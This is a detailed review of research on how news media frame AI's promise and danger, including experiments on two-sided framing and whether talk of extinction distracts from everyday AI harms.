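A larger and more recent dataset puts a rough upper limit on the share of two-sided articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of them, or 38 percent. A two-sided article must mention a negative effect, so if the classification is about right, at most 38 percent of the articles were two-sided. The true share is probably well below that, because some of the 16,312 will have mentioned no benefits.

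The balance of promise and threat in AI coverage also varies by country and newspaper. Dolan (2025), in *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds*, describes research showing that conservative newspapers in South Korea stressed AI's benefits while progressive ones stressed its risks. *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic* examined a sample of 35 articles on AI and COVID-19 and found that American newspapers leaned towards optimism, while European ones weighed risks and benefits more evenly.

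### How much coverage concerns extinction

Allaham and colleagues also sorted the harms in their 16,312 articles. One article could contain several kinds.

| Kind of harm | Share of articles that reported harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
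| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Economic harms appeared in 25 percent of these articles, more than three times as many as existential ones. Existential risk appeared in under 3 percent of all 42,853 articles about AI. The share mentioning extinction-level harm may be even lower, since the category also included wars and cyber conflicts that humanity could survive. But the figures could also be too low, because GPT-4o missed some cases. The researchers kept only those categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the examples that human coders had identified.

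News coverage also treats extinction more vaguely than other dangers. Chuan and colleagues rated how specifically each newspaper article discussed the risks and benefits it mentioned. Misuse, job loss and privacy scored higher than any benefit, while threats to human existence scored relatively low.

Coverage of AI's harms varies somewhat with an outlet's political leaning. Existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of the articles about harms in right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent in left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, again used GPT-4o and compared 12,385 articles about AI's harms from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45 percent of the South African articles and 25 percent of the Israeli ones. Within the United States, they appeared in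 37 percent of articles from left-leaning outlets and 26 percent from right-leaning ones.

This second study grouped extinction with ordinary faults, under failures of system safety. The examples that Allaham and colleagues give suggest that, within this category, left-leaning outlets wrote about ChatGPT's flimsy guardrails and right-leaning ones about AI annihilating humankind. Coverage of discrimination was similarly split. A left-leaning outlet might report that mortgage software turned down applicants of colour, while a right-leaning one might complain that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Two audiences can therefore appear equally concerned about discrimination while having almost no worries in common.

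Both datasets stop in October 2024, so they miss the warnings of September 2026 and the space editors gave them. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (2026) is more recent, but it examined only 44 stories from Al Jazeera English, CNA and CNN, all about AI in journalism. It remains uncertain how much of the news in 2025 and 2026 concerned extinction.

### Why the counts disagree

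Part of the disagreement about whether coverage is positive or negative comes from the method of counting. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) analysed the same newspapers twice, once with eleven trained readers and once with software. The sample covered one quality paper and one tabloid from each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, from November 2020 to November 2022. The readers found some interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles.

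"Progress" was the most common frame in both the hand coding (36 percent) and the software coding (30 percent). But the readers judged most uses of it favourable to AI, while the software classed most as unfavourable. The economic frame showed the same reversal. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the software's poor handling of context. For example, a hypothetical story about a program that spots tumours early would contain many words such as "cancer" and "death", so software that scores words might rate it as negative. Nguyen and Hekman also scored tone from words, so their finding that coverage became more negative could partly reflect a change in subject matter.

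Headlines produce another distortion because editors write them to attract attention and have little room for a second idea. A two-sided article can easily run under a one-sided headline, and Roe and Perkins had no theme for headlines that gave both promise and danger. Their results help show what people who only skim the news see, but they can't show how balanced the articles were.

Studies of AI news also differ in which outlets they sample. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that the *New York Times* supplied most of the data in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies. They left it out because it charges for access, and used free sites such as the *Daily Mail*. A difference between their results and older ones could therefore reflect the choice of newspapers rather than a change over time. Their own before-and-after comparison avoids this problem because it follows the same sites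 through the launch of ChatGPT, so it is better evidence that coverage turned towards danger than any comparison between separate studies.

### Mazur's claim about the amount of coverage

In the early 1980s, the American sociologist Allan Mazur argued that the amount of coverage may matter more than its tone. When people are disputing a technology, he claimed, more coverage increases public opposition even if the coverage is balanced, and opposition declines once journalists lose interest. A reader who sees the dispute in the paper every day may forget the arguments but remember that experts disagree about safety, and so oppose the technology as a precaution. If Mazur is right, even fair, two-sided coverage of AI can increase opposition to it.

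Mazur drew on the disputes over nuclear power and over adding fluoride to drinking water, in which opposition and coverage rose together. Chuan and colleagues cite Dorothy Nelkin's related observation that people consumed less of a product based on a controversial technology after the news covered the controversy. The earlier finding that texts about high risk change opinions more than texts about high benefit would also help explain such a pattern. But an accident can increase both coverage and opposition, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did. Protesters also attract reporters, so the opposition may have caused some of the coverage.

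The most relevant evidence on AI comes from a March 2020 survey in which Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought of artificial intelligence. About 13 percent gave an answer that fit the Pandora's box frame, and 9 percent gave one that fit the social progress frame. Nearly half just named something technical, such as robots or computers. People who followed technology news almost every day had roughly twice the odds of mentioning either frame as people who hardly followed it. This is consistent with the idea that people think about AI in terms they get from the news.

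These readers did not necessarily hold a two-sided view. Only 1 percent of respondents mentioned both frames in the same answer, although the survey asked for a first thought and many people typed a single word. Only about a fifth of the Pandora's box answers mentioned the end of the world or a takeover by AI, and others were about surveillance or lost jobs.

The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. Those who had followed technology news most closely had become more favourable to AI relative to those who had followed it least, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, after adjusting for earlier attitudes, age, education and politics. This seems to count against Mazur's view, since the people who presumably saw the most coverage moved towards support. Brewer and colleagues prefer the "loudness hypothesis", which holds that the more common frame has more influence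 on opinion. Social progress was the more common frame in 2020.

But the result does not directly test Mazur's claim, which was about openly disputed technologies and what happens to a whole public when coverage increases. Brewer and colleagues compared heavy and light readers over six months in which AI was hardly a national controversy. One of their findings is even consistent with Mazur's claim. The news they sampled framed AI as social progress more often than as Pandora's box, yet the public mentioned Pandora's box more often. Brewer and colleagues suggest that people also draw on their own reasoning and on the wider culture.

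Suppose a newspaper goes from publishing 10 balanced articles on AI a month to 100. The loudness hypothesis predicts no change in its readers' support for AI, because neither side gets more coverage than the other. Mazur's hypothesis predicts more opposition. We can't use the months after ChatGPT's launch to test which is right, because coverage increased and also focused more on danger, so both hypotheses predict more opposition. A fair test needs a period in which the amount of coverage changed but its balance stayed the same.

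### How a warning grows as it spreads

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and their colleagues proposed a broader account, which they called the social amplification of risk. They wanted to explain why experts consider some hazards minor and yet the public reacts strongly to them. The process has four steps:

1. Something happens, such as an accident, a leak or a scientific report.
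2. Scientists, reporters, campaigners, officials and friends pass on the news. Each selects some details, drops others and adds an interpretation, which can make the danger seem larger or smaller.
3. People respond to the version that reaches them, for example by avoiding a product or demanding a law.
4. Those responses harm people and firms that the original event never touched, and may become news themselves.

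The standard example is a 1987 radiation accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia. Scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died. About 112,000 people went for screening, and 249 of them were contaminated. Elsewhere in Brazil, buyers avoided the region's farm produce and some hotels turned away its residents.

Some episodes in the history of AI coverage look like the second step. Imbrie and colleagues note that the killer robots storyline peaked in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was actively engaging the press, and rose again in 2017, when the short film *Slaughterbots* spread widely online. They cite no killing by a robot in either case. Articles with this storyline mentioned Elon Musk more often than anyone else. The timing of the two increases suggests that the campaign and the film may have led to more articles, but Imbrie and colleagues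 did not measure whether they did, or whether readers became more afraid.

Conversation should also amplify risk, and the panel study by Brewer and colleagues offers some evidence that it does. Among frequent viewers of science fiction, those who regularly talked about technology ended the study much less supportive of AI than those who never did, with estimated scores of 1.77 and 2.65 on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who followed technology news closely, those who regularly talked about it were more supportive, at 2.70 against 2.36. Talking seems to have strengthened the impressions people already had from science fiction or technology news. The effects were modest, and the combinations of news, films and talk explained less than one additional percent of the variation in attitudes.

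That pattern also shows a weakness of the theory. Conversation that makes people more afraid counts as amplification and conversation that reassures them counts as attenuation, so almost any result fits unless researchers say in advance which they expect. Mazur's claim is cruder but easier to refute, since a clear rise in balanced coverage without a rise in opposition would count against it.

The theory does help distinguish the two classes of harm. Everyday harms produce events that reporters can describe, such as the wrongful arrest of a woman eight months pregnant after a facial recognition error. Extinction-level harm has produced no such event, so news about it has to begin with someone's prediction. Readers then have little basis for judging the danger except who made the prediction and how the reporter described them.

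## The first experiments that showed people both sides, 2018 to 2021

A two-sided article gives readers two opposing descriptions of AI. Political scientists had a theory about such cases years before anyone ran an experiment on AI. Dennis Chong and James Druckman set out an influential version in 2007. They were thinking of politics, where rival parties describe the same issue in competing ways.

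### How opposed frames compete

In this theory, people build an opinion from considerations, which are separate thoughts that count for or against something, such as "AI may help doctors" or "AI may escape control". *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis by Lucy Obozintsev, explains three conditions that a consideration has to meet before it can affect an opinion:

1. It must be *available*, meaning that the person has it stored in memory and understands it.
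2. It must be *accessible*, meaning that it is likely to come to mind. Repeated exposure to a frame makes this more likely.
3. It must be *applicable*, meaning that the person thinks it relevant. Someone may know that advanced AI costs a lot to develop, yet dismiss this as irrelevant to whether AI is safe.

A warning about runaway machines gave most Americans little new information, because films had already given them the idea. In the March 2020 survey by Brewer and colleagues, some people mentioned it without prompting. A news story could still bring the idea to mind when someone was forming an opinion.

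Frames also differ in strength. According to Chong and Druckman, a frame is stronger if it comes from a credible source, appeals to values that most people share, and doesn't contradict what the reader already firmly believes. Strength matters most when an article gives each side equal space, because neither frame then has the advantage of more coverage.

In a made-up example, suppose support for AI averages 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read nothing, 2.8 among people who read only good news, and 2.2 among people who read only a warning. The theory allows several results for people who read both.

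| Response to reading both | Average support | Differences between readers |
|---|---|---|
| The frames cancel | About 2.5 | No larger than without a message |
| The warning is stronger | Closer to 2.2 | No clear prediction |
| The good news is stronger | Closer to 2.8 | No clear prediction |
| People fall back on their values | Perhaps 2.5 | Follow readers' values closely |

The last row reflects work by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, who found in 2004 that people tend to favour the frame that fits their values and resist the other. Some may even argue silently against the unwelcome frame and end up further from it than they began. An average of 2.5 could therefore mean that readers moved to the middle, or that cautious readers and enthusiasts each went back to their own side. Researchers can tell these apart only by looking at who gave which answers.

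Earlier research did not settle whether positive or negative frames would be stronger for AI. Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that people trust bad news about risks more than good news. But when Michael Cobb tested frames for nanotechnology in 2005, positive ones were sometimes almost as effective as negative ones.

### Gadgets that read emotions

In March 2018 Obozintsev offered about 300 students on communication courses at an American university extra credit for taking a survey, and 176 completed it. Each read one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about devices that detect emotions. Every version began with a family shouting at an iPhone's navigation system, then described software that recognises moods from faces or voices.

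The social progress version added a passage on how such devices might help doctors find more efficient treatments. The Pandora's box version added a passage on possible misuse, such as an insurer raising its fees for customers who seemed depressed or an employer reprimanding bored staff. The two-sided version contained both passages, with the benefits first, and the control version contained neither.

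The dangers in the Pandora's box passage were all everyday harms, and despite the frame's name, nothing in it ran out of control. The experiment therefore tested a two-sided message about ordinary misuse, not extinction.

Students then answered questions on 12 outcomes, including their hope and enthusiasm, their worry and fear, and whether AI would do more harm than good. For each outcome, Obozintsev tested the effect of the benefits passage, the effect of the risks passage, and whether the effect of either passage depended on the presence of the other. Only one of the 36 tests was significant. The benefits passage increased hope and enthusiasm more when the article also contained the risks (*P* = 0.03).

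Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the article more credible. Most students mentioned a threat to humanity when asked what AI brought to mind, whichever version they had read. Their answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "The Terminator". An article that offered only benefits would have clashed with these beliefs, and Chong and Druckman's theory implies that a frame that does so is weak.

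The explanation is plausible, but the result may be due to chance. If the articles had no effect, 36 tests would still produce about two significant results on average, and a Bonferroni correction would raise the *P* value from 0.03 to 1. The thesis also doesn't directly compare students who read both passages with those who read neither. Obozintsev did not check whether anyone had read the article, and the reported tests imply 184 participants, not 176.

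One of the null results bears on whether a bad feeling about AI spreads from one danger to others. In Obozintsev's experiment, the passage about insurers and employers had no detectable effect on how worried students were that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. But each version had only about 46 readers. With groups that small, a difference must reach roughly 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and most effects of short messages are smaller, so the experiment could easily have missed a real spillover.

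### A sentence about the end of humanity

Two years later Bingaman and colleagues, including the supervisor of Obozintsev's thesis, used the same four-way comparison with about eleven times as many people. Their 1,936 participants came from a panel that represents American adults, and answered online between 17 and 27 March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI as the ability of machines to make decisions and think in ways similar to humans. Three of the four groups then read what "some say" about AI:

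- Social progress: AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems".
- Pandora's box: AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity".
- Both: the two sentences together, in random order.

Participants then said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, publicly funding research on it, and banning it. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three into an index of support for AI, from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support), with 2 as neutral.

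| Text | People | Mean support | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frame | 469 | 2.50 | 0.93 |
| Social progress | 504 | 2.59 | 0.91 |
| Pandora's box | 490 | 2.41 | 0.93 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 | 0.86 |

All four groups leaned slightly towards support, including the one that read only the warning about the end of humanity. After a Bonferroni correction, the only significant difference was between people who read only the good news and people who read only the warning. The groups that read both or neither did not differ significantly from any other group.

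The paper's overall mean of 2.65 cannot be right if the four group means are correct, because it is higher than all of them. Weighting the group means by group size gives 2.51. The overall standard deviation of 0.74 has a similar problem, since it is lower than every group's. The group figures are more trustworthy because they agree with the paper's table of variances, which implies a mean of about 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.91.

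### How precise the two-sided result is

A difference that isn't significant may still be real, and the group figures contain enough information to calculate how large an effect the data allow. For the difference between reading both frames and reading only the warning, the steps are:

1. Subtract the means: 2.55 − 2.41 = 0.14.
2. Square each group's standard deviation, divide by the number of people in the group, and add the results: 0.86²/473 + 0.93²/490 = 0.00333.
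3. Take the square root, which gives a standard error of 0.058.
4. Multiply by 1.96 to get the margin for a 95 percent interval, which is 0.11.

The interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.25. The same steps give the other rows in the table below. The survey's weights would probably widen all these intervals a little.

| Comparison | Difference in support | 95% interval | *P* before correction | *P* after Bonferroni |
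|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social progress − Pandora's box | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.29 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Both − Pandora's box | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| Social progress − no frame | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| No frame − Pandora's box | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| Both − no frame | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Social progress − both | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 | 0.5 | 1 |

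Adding good news to the warning seems to have raised support for AI by 0.14 points, but the difference is significant only without correction for multiple comparisons. Corrected for six comparisons, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.29. The difference is also not significant under the Holm method. It is significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, but so narrowly that rounding in the published means could change the result. Bingaman and colleagues had predicted that people who read both frames would support AI more than people who read only the warning, which makes the difference more believable than one they had not predicted.

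They write that they failed to find evidence that competing frames neutralise each other. This is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the frames did not neutralise each other. The average for people who read both frames was more than three-quarters of the way from the "warning only" average to the "good news only" average. The 0.18 difference passed the corrected test and the 0.14 difference did not, but the 0.04 gap between them could easily be chance.

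The data count against the possibility that the warning overpowered the good news. If it had, the two-sided group should have averaged about 2.41, like the group that read only the warning, but it averaged 2.55. The study can't distinguish between the frames cancelling exactly, which should have produced an average of about 2.50, and the good news winning, which should have produced about 2.59.

Compared with no frame, the two-sided message is unlikely to have lowered average support for AI by more than a trivial amount. The interval for its effect runs from a decrease of 0.06, or about 0.07 standard deviations, to an increase of 0.16. This is mildly surprising after the research on nuclear power, in which texts about high risk had more influence than texts about high benefit. Here each frame alone moved support by 0.09 points, in opposite directions, although neither change was large enough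 to rule out chance.

A study would need about 1,000 people per group, twice as many as Bingaman and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.14 after correcting for six comparisons. It would need nearly 8,000 per group for the same chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05.

The effects were small partly because participants read only a sentence or two, once, and answered immediately. Bingaman and colleagues note that frames may have larger effects inside full news stories, when people see them repeatedly, or when they describe a risk to the reader personally. Even so, Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 framing experiments on political issues in *Real, but Limited* and found that framing had real but limited effects, so a modest result for AI is not unusual.

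### Did people fall back on their values?

Answers were slightly less spread out among people who read the two-sided message than in the control group, who read no frame (standard deviations of 0.86 and 0.93). If the message had sent many people to opposite extremes, their answers should have been more spread out, even with an average near the control group's. The smaller spread looks more like a move to the middle ground, but a gap of that size could be chance. The spread alone also doesn't rule out that people went back to their values, because they can do that without becoming more divided than they were before.

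Bingaman and colleagues also tested whether the messages' effects varied with gender, education, age, political party and attendance at religious services. There were 15 possible interactions between these traits and the text, the pictures or both. Five were significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The effect of the text varied with gender and religious attendance, but not detectably with party. The paper doesn't report the direction of these differences, so we can't tell whether religious readers, who were less favourable to AI overall, resisted the good news.

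The order of the two sentences made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that readers are swayed by whichever side comes last, because the sentences were only a line apart. In a long article, the warning might come twenty paragraphs after the cures, or a reader might stop before reaching it.

### Siri or the Terminator

News stories about AI usually come with a picture, so Bingaman and colleagues also randomly assigned people to see no picture, an Amazon smart speaker with the Siri logo, two friendly humanoid robots, or film villains (a Terminator with the logo of Skynet, its fictional maker, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films). Combining the four texts with the four image conditions made 16 groups of about 120 people each.

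Pictures alone had no significant effect on support, but the effect of the text depended on which picture came with it (*P* = 0.01). Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the social progress sentence beside Siri and the smart speaker, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the warning beside the film villains. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a matching picture helps readers see what a sentence implies about AI. A picture of the Terminator alone may only remind people of a film they enjoyed.

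The 0.48-point gap is between the highest and lowest of 16 averages, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.18-point effect of text alone. Even if neither text nor pictures had any effect, the highest and lowest of 16 groups this size would differ by about 0.3 points on average. The matching pattern is more persuasive than the size of the gap, because earlier research had also found the strongest effects when text and images agreed.

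The pictures also make the two-sided result harder to interpret. About three-quarters of the people in every text group saw one, including the control group, so some people in the "no frame" condition saw a picture of a Terminator. The 2.55 for the two-sided message is an average over people who saw a smart speaker, a friendly robot, a Terminator or no picture. Only about 120 people read both sentences without a picture. Comparing them with the 120 or so who saw neither text nor picture would give a margin of error of about 0.23 points either way, too wide to detect effects the size of those the frames had here.

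A picture of the Terminator above a news story that gives equal space to cures and catastrophe may therefore strengthen the catastrophe side, even if the text is balanced. However, the experiment found this kind of reinforcement most clearly for one-sided texts.

### Support for AI is not belief about catastrophe

Bingaman and colleagues showed people a claim about the end of humanity but did not ask whether they believed it. Their index measures general support for AI, including through two policy questions, one on research funding and one on a ban. It does not cover the likelihood or severity of extinction, or how worried people were.

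These could easily have changed without changing the index. A woman who read both sentences might become more convinced that AI could kill everyone. She might then want the government to fund research on making AI safe, which would raise her answer on public funding by one point. She might also become less opposed to a ban, which would lower her reversed answer on that question by one point. Her average would stay the same, and the experiment would record no effect.

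The single index also can't show whether readers judged risks and benefits separately. Obozintsev came closer by asking about hope and worry separately and about a threat to human existence, but that article was about mood-reading devices, and too few participants read it.

Paul Brewer, one of the four researchers behind the 2020 experiment, tested competing messages again in *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024). The survey showed 1,035 Americans tweets about AI image generators, with competing interpretations in one condition. The dispute in those tweets was about art and artists' concerns, an everyday harm, rather than human survival.

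The 2020 result is limited evidence about readers today because the survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT. At the time, most people's direct experience of AI was a voice assistant, and a warning about the end of humanity probably sounded like science fiction. The same warning might now remind readers of a statement signed by leading AI scientists, which would make it a stronger frame by Chong and Druckman's standard of credibility. It might also have less effect because so many readers have already heard it.

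## Does talk of extinction distract from everyday harms? The dispute and its test, 2023 to 2025

The scientists' statement on extinction came out on 30 May 2023, and its signatories made it international news. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) in the *New York Times*, but Meta's leaders did not.

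Politicians took up the warning quickly. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, replied that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil note in *AI going rogue?* (2026). In November Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

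The statement was one-sided and narrow, because it left out AI's everyday harms as well as its benefits. The accompanying press release did call it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing, but anyone who saw only the statement itself would have missed that.

### The complaint

In June *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two complaints in it. The first is that stories of an all-powerful AI encourage countries to race to build one, and that this race brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that the stories let a small group of executives and engineers dominate the debate, so people with other concerns go unheard.

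Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI, and Emily Bender, a linguist, went further that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms that people already suffer, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They called the risk of extinction imaginary and accused AI companies' labs of using it to misdirect regulators. As an example, they cited the voluntary promises that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they considered toothless. They wanted lawmakers to rely on independent research into present harms.

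People also argued over money and recruits. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes two camps, one worried about social harms and the other about keeping advanced AI under control. People in the first camp complained that the second was better at recruiting students and getting sympathisers into influential jobs. Some in the second camp denied any imbalance.

The term "distraction hypothesis" covers several claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on another.

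| What talk of extinction might use up | Who would be distracted | What a researcher would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | The public | People rate everyday harms lower after reading about extinction |
| Attention | Editors and readers | Fewer stories about bias or job loss, and fewer searches for them |
| Money and staff | Foundations and universities | Grants and recruits move to work on extinction |
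| Political time | Lawmakers and regulators | New laws leave out everyday harms |

### The replies

The philosopher Huw Price answered *Nature* with a rule from safety engineering that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could ruin its rocket seals, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100.

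Price suggests that the limit on acceptable risk from AI should be at least as strict as for commercial flights, which have about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That is 500,000 times the flight accident rate, so the risk could still exceed Price's limit even if the researchers' guess is far too high.

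One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this would be a problem for tiny probabilities, but replies that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. Hanna and Bender would not accept those probabilities. Evidence about distraction can't settle that disagreement, because any attention extinction gets is wasted if it is a fantasy, even if nobody worries less about bias, while losing some attention to bias might be acceptable if the chance of extinction is 5 percent.

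Others denied that people had to choose between addressing everyday harms and preventing extinction. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Price made a similar point about regulation, arguing that the rules governments adopt now may limit what they can do later. He admitted that time and money are finite, but thought this was a reason for the two camps to work together.

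Swoboda and colleagues examined the complaint one premise at a time. The first premise, as they state it, is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, gives executives more say over policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't yet exist. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

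Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence on the middle question. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Executives in many industries influence policy because they have money, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down their products' dangers. The researchers conclude that the complaint is largely unsupported, though they concede some trade-offs. For example, cleaning racist text out of training data might do nothing to stop a system from pursuing goals of its own.

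Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party. Its argument is also a better reason to ask for evidence that talk of extinction drew investment than to conclude that it didn't. ChatGPT could explain the investment, but talk of extinction may still have added to it.

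### Do people have a fixed stock of worry?

The claim about the public assumes that worry is limited, so a person who becomes more afraid of one danger becomes less afraid of others. The psychologist Elke Weber called this the finite pool of worry. In an early test in 2004, Argentine farmers made the same planting decisions in two scenarios and rated several worries from 0 to 10 in each. The second scenario included a forecast of bad weather. In that scenario, the farmers worried more about climate and less about politics, although the political situation was the same in both. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, cite similar results from Japan after the 2011 earthquake and from Britain and the United States after the 2008 recession.

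COVID-19 allowed a much larger test, because it gave nearly everyone a new worry at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the country was still under fairly strict lockdown. Their answers did not change significantly on three of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent COVID-19.

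But people did talk about climate change less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in its first six months. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that as attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. They conclude that attention may be finite, but that there is little evidence that worry is.

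A danger that drops out of the news might still come to seem less serious over time. Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist at CU Boulder, and his colleagues found that people thought an environmental risk more frightening after focusing on it even briefly. The British panel showed no drop in worry about climate change after three months of lockdown, but people had been hearing about climate change for decades. They have had much less time to form a settled view of biased hiring software, so worry about it might fade more easily.

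Support for policies may fall more easily than worry does. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment in which Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about climate. A German experiment found no such fall in willingness to support climate action during the war in Ukraine.

AI also differs from all these cases because the risk of extinction and the everyday harms come from the same technology. A virus and a warming planet have little in common, but a frightening story about AI may make a reader think worse of everything AI does. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls this spread of worry from one danger to others "affect generalization" and treats it as a rival prediction to the finite pool of worry. The affect heuristic also predicts that worry about one AI danger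 will spread to others.

### Three experiments with headlines

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's everyday harms. They recruited all their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies, and let no one take part twice.

| | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
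| Study 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| Study 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

The researchers collected real headlines with their opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. A computer assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five items each, about extinction-level harm, everyday harms or AI's benefits, so no group read about both harms and benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing.

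Participants then rated statements about all three subjects. Study 1 used the original question about what AI will or could cause, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. Study 2 replaced it with separate questions about likelihood and impact, and Study 3 used all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted *P* values allow for the large number of tests.

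| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | *P* | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-level harm: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Everyday harm: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Everyday harm: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
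| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Everyday harm: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The article's main text reports this effect only for capability, and Hoes and Gilardi had come to suspect that this measure mixes likelihood with impact. So the evidence that the headlines made a catastrophe seem more likely is weaker than the abstract's phrase "increase concerns" suggests.

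Six of the seven estimates for everyday harm are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, but only one remains significant after adjustment. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing everyday harm, and this increase was about two-thirds as large as the one for extinction. Affect generalization, in which worry about one risk spreads to others, would produce this result. The effect was smaller in Study 3 and not significant after adjustment, so the spread of worry is also unproven.

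The exception is the rating of impact in Study 2. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of everyday harms, if they happened, 0.42 points out of ten lower. The adjusted *P* value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold, but the result is still some evidence of an effect. When Study 3 repeated the question, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction.

The Study 3 estimate of 0.11 has a *P* value of 0.45, which puts it about 0.76 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore about 0.145 (0.11 / 0.76), and the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. That range is consistent with a small distraction effect, but not with one as large as in Study 2.

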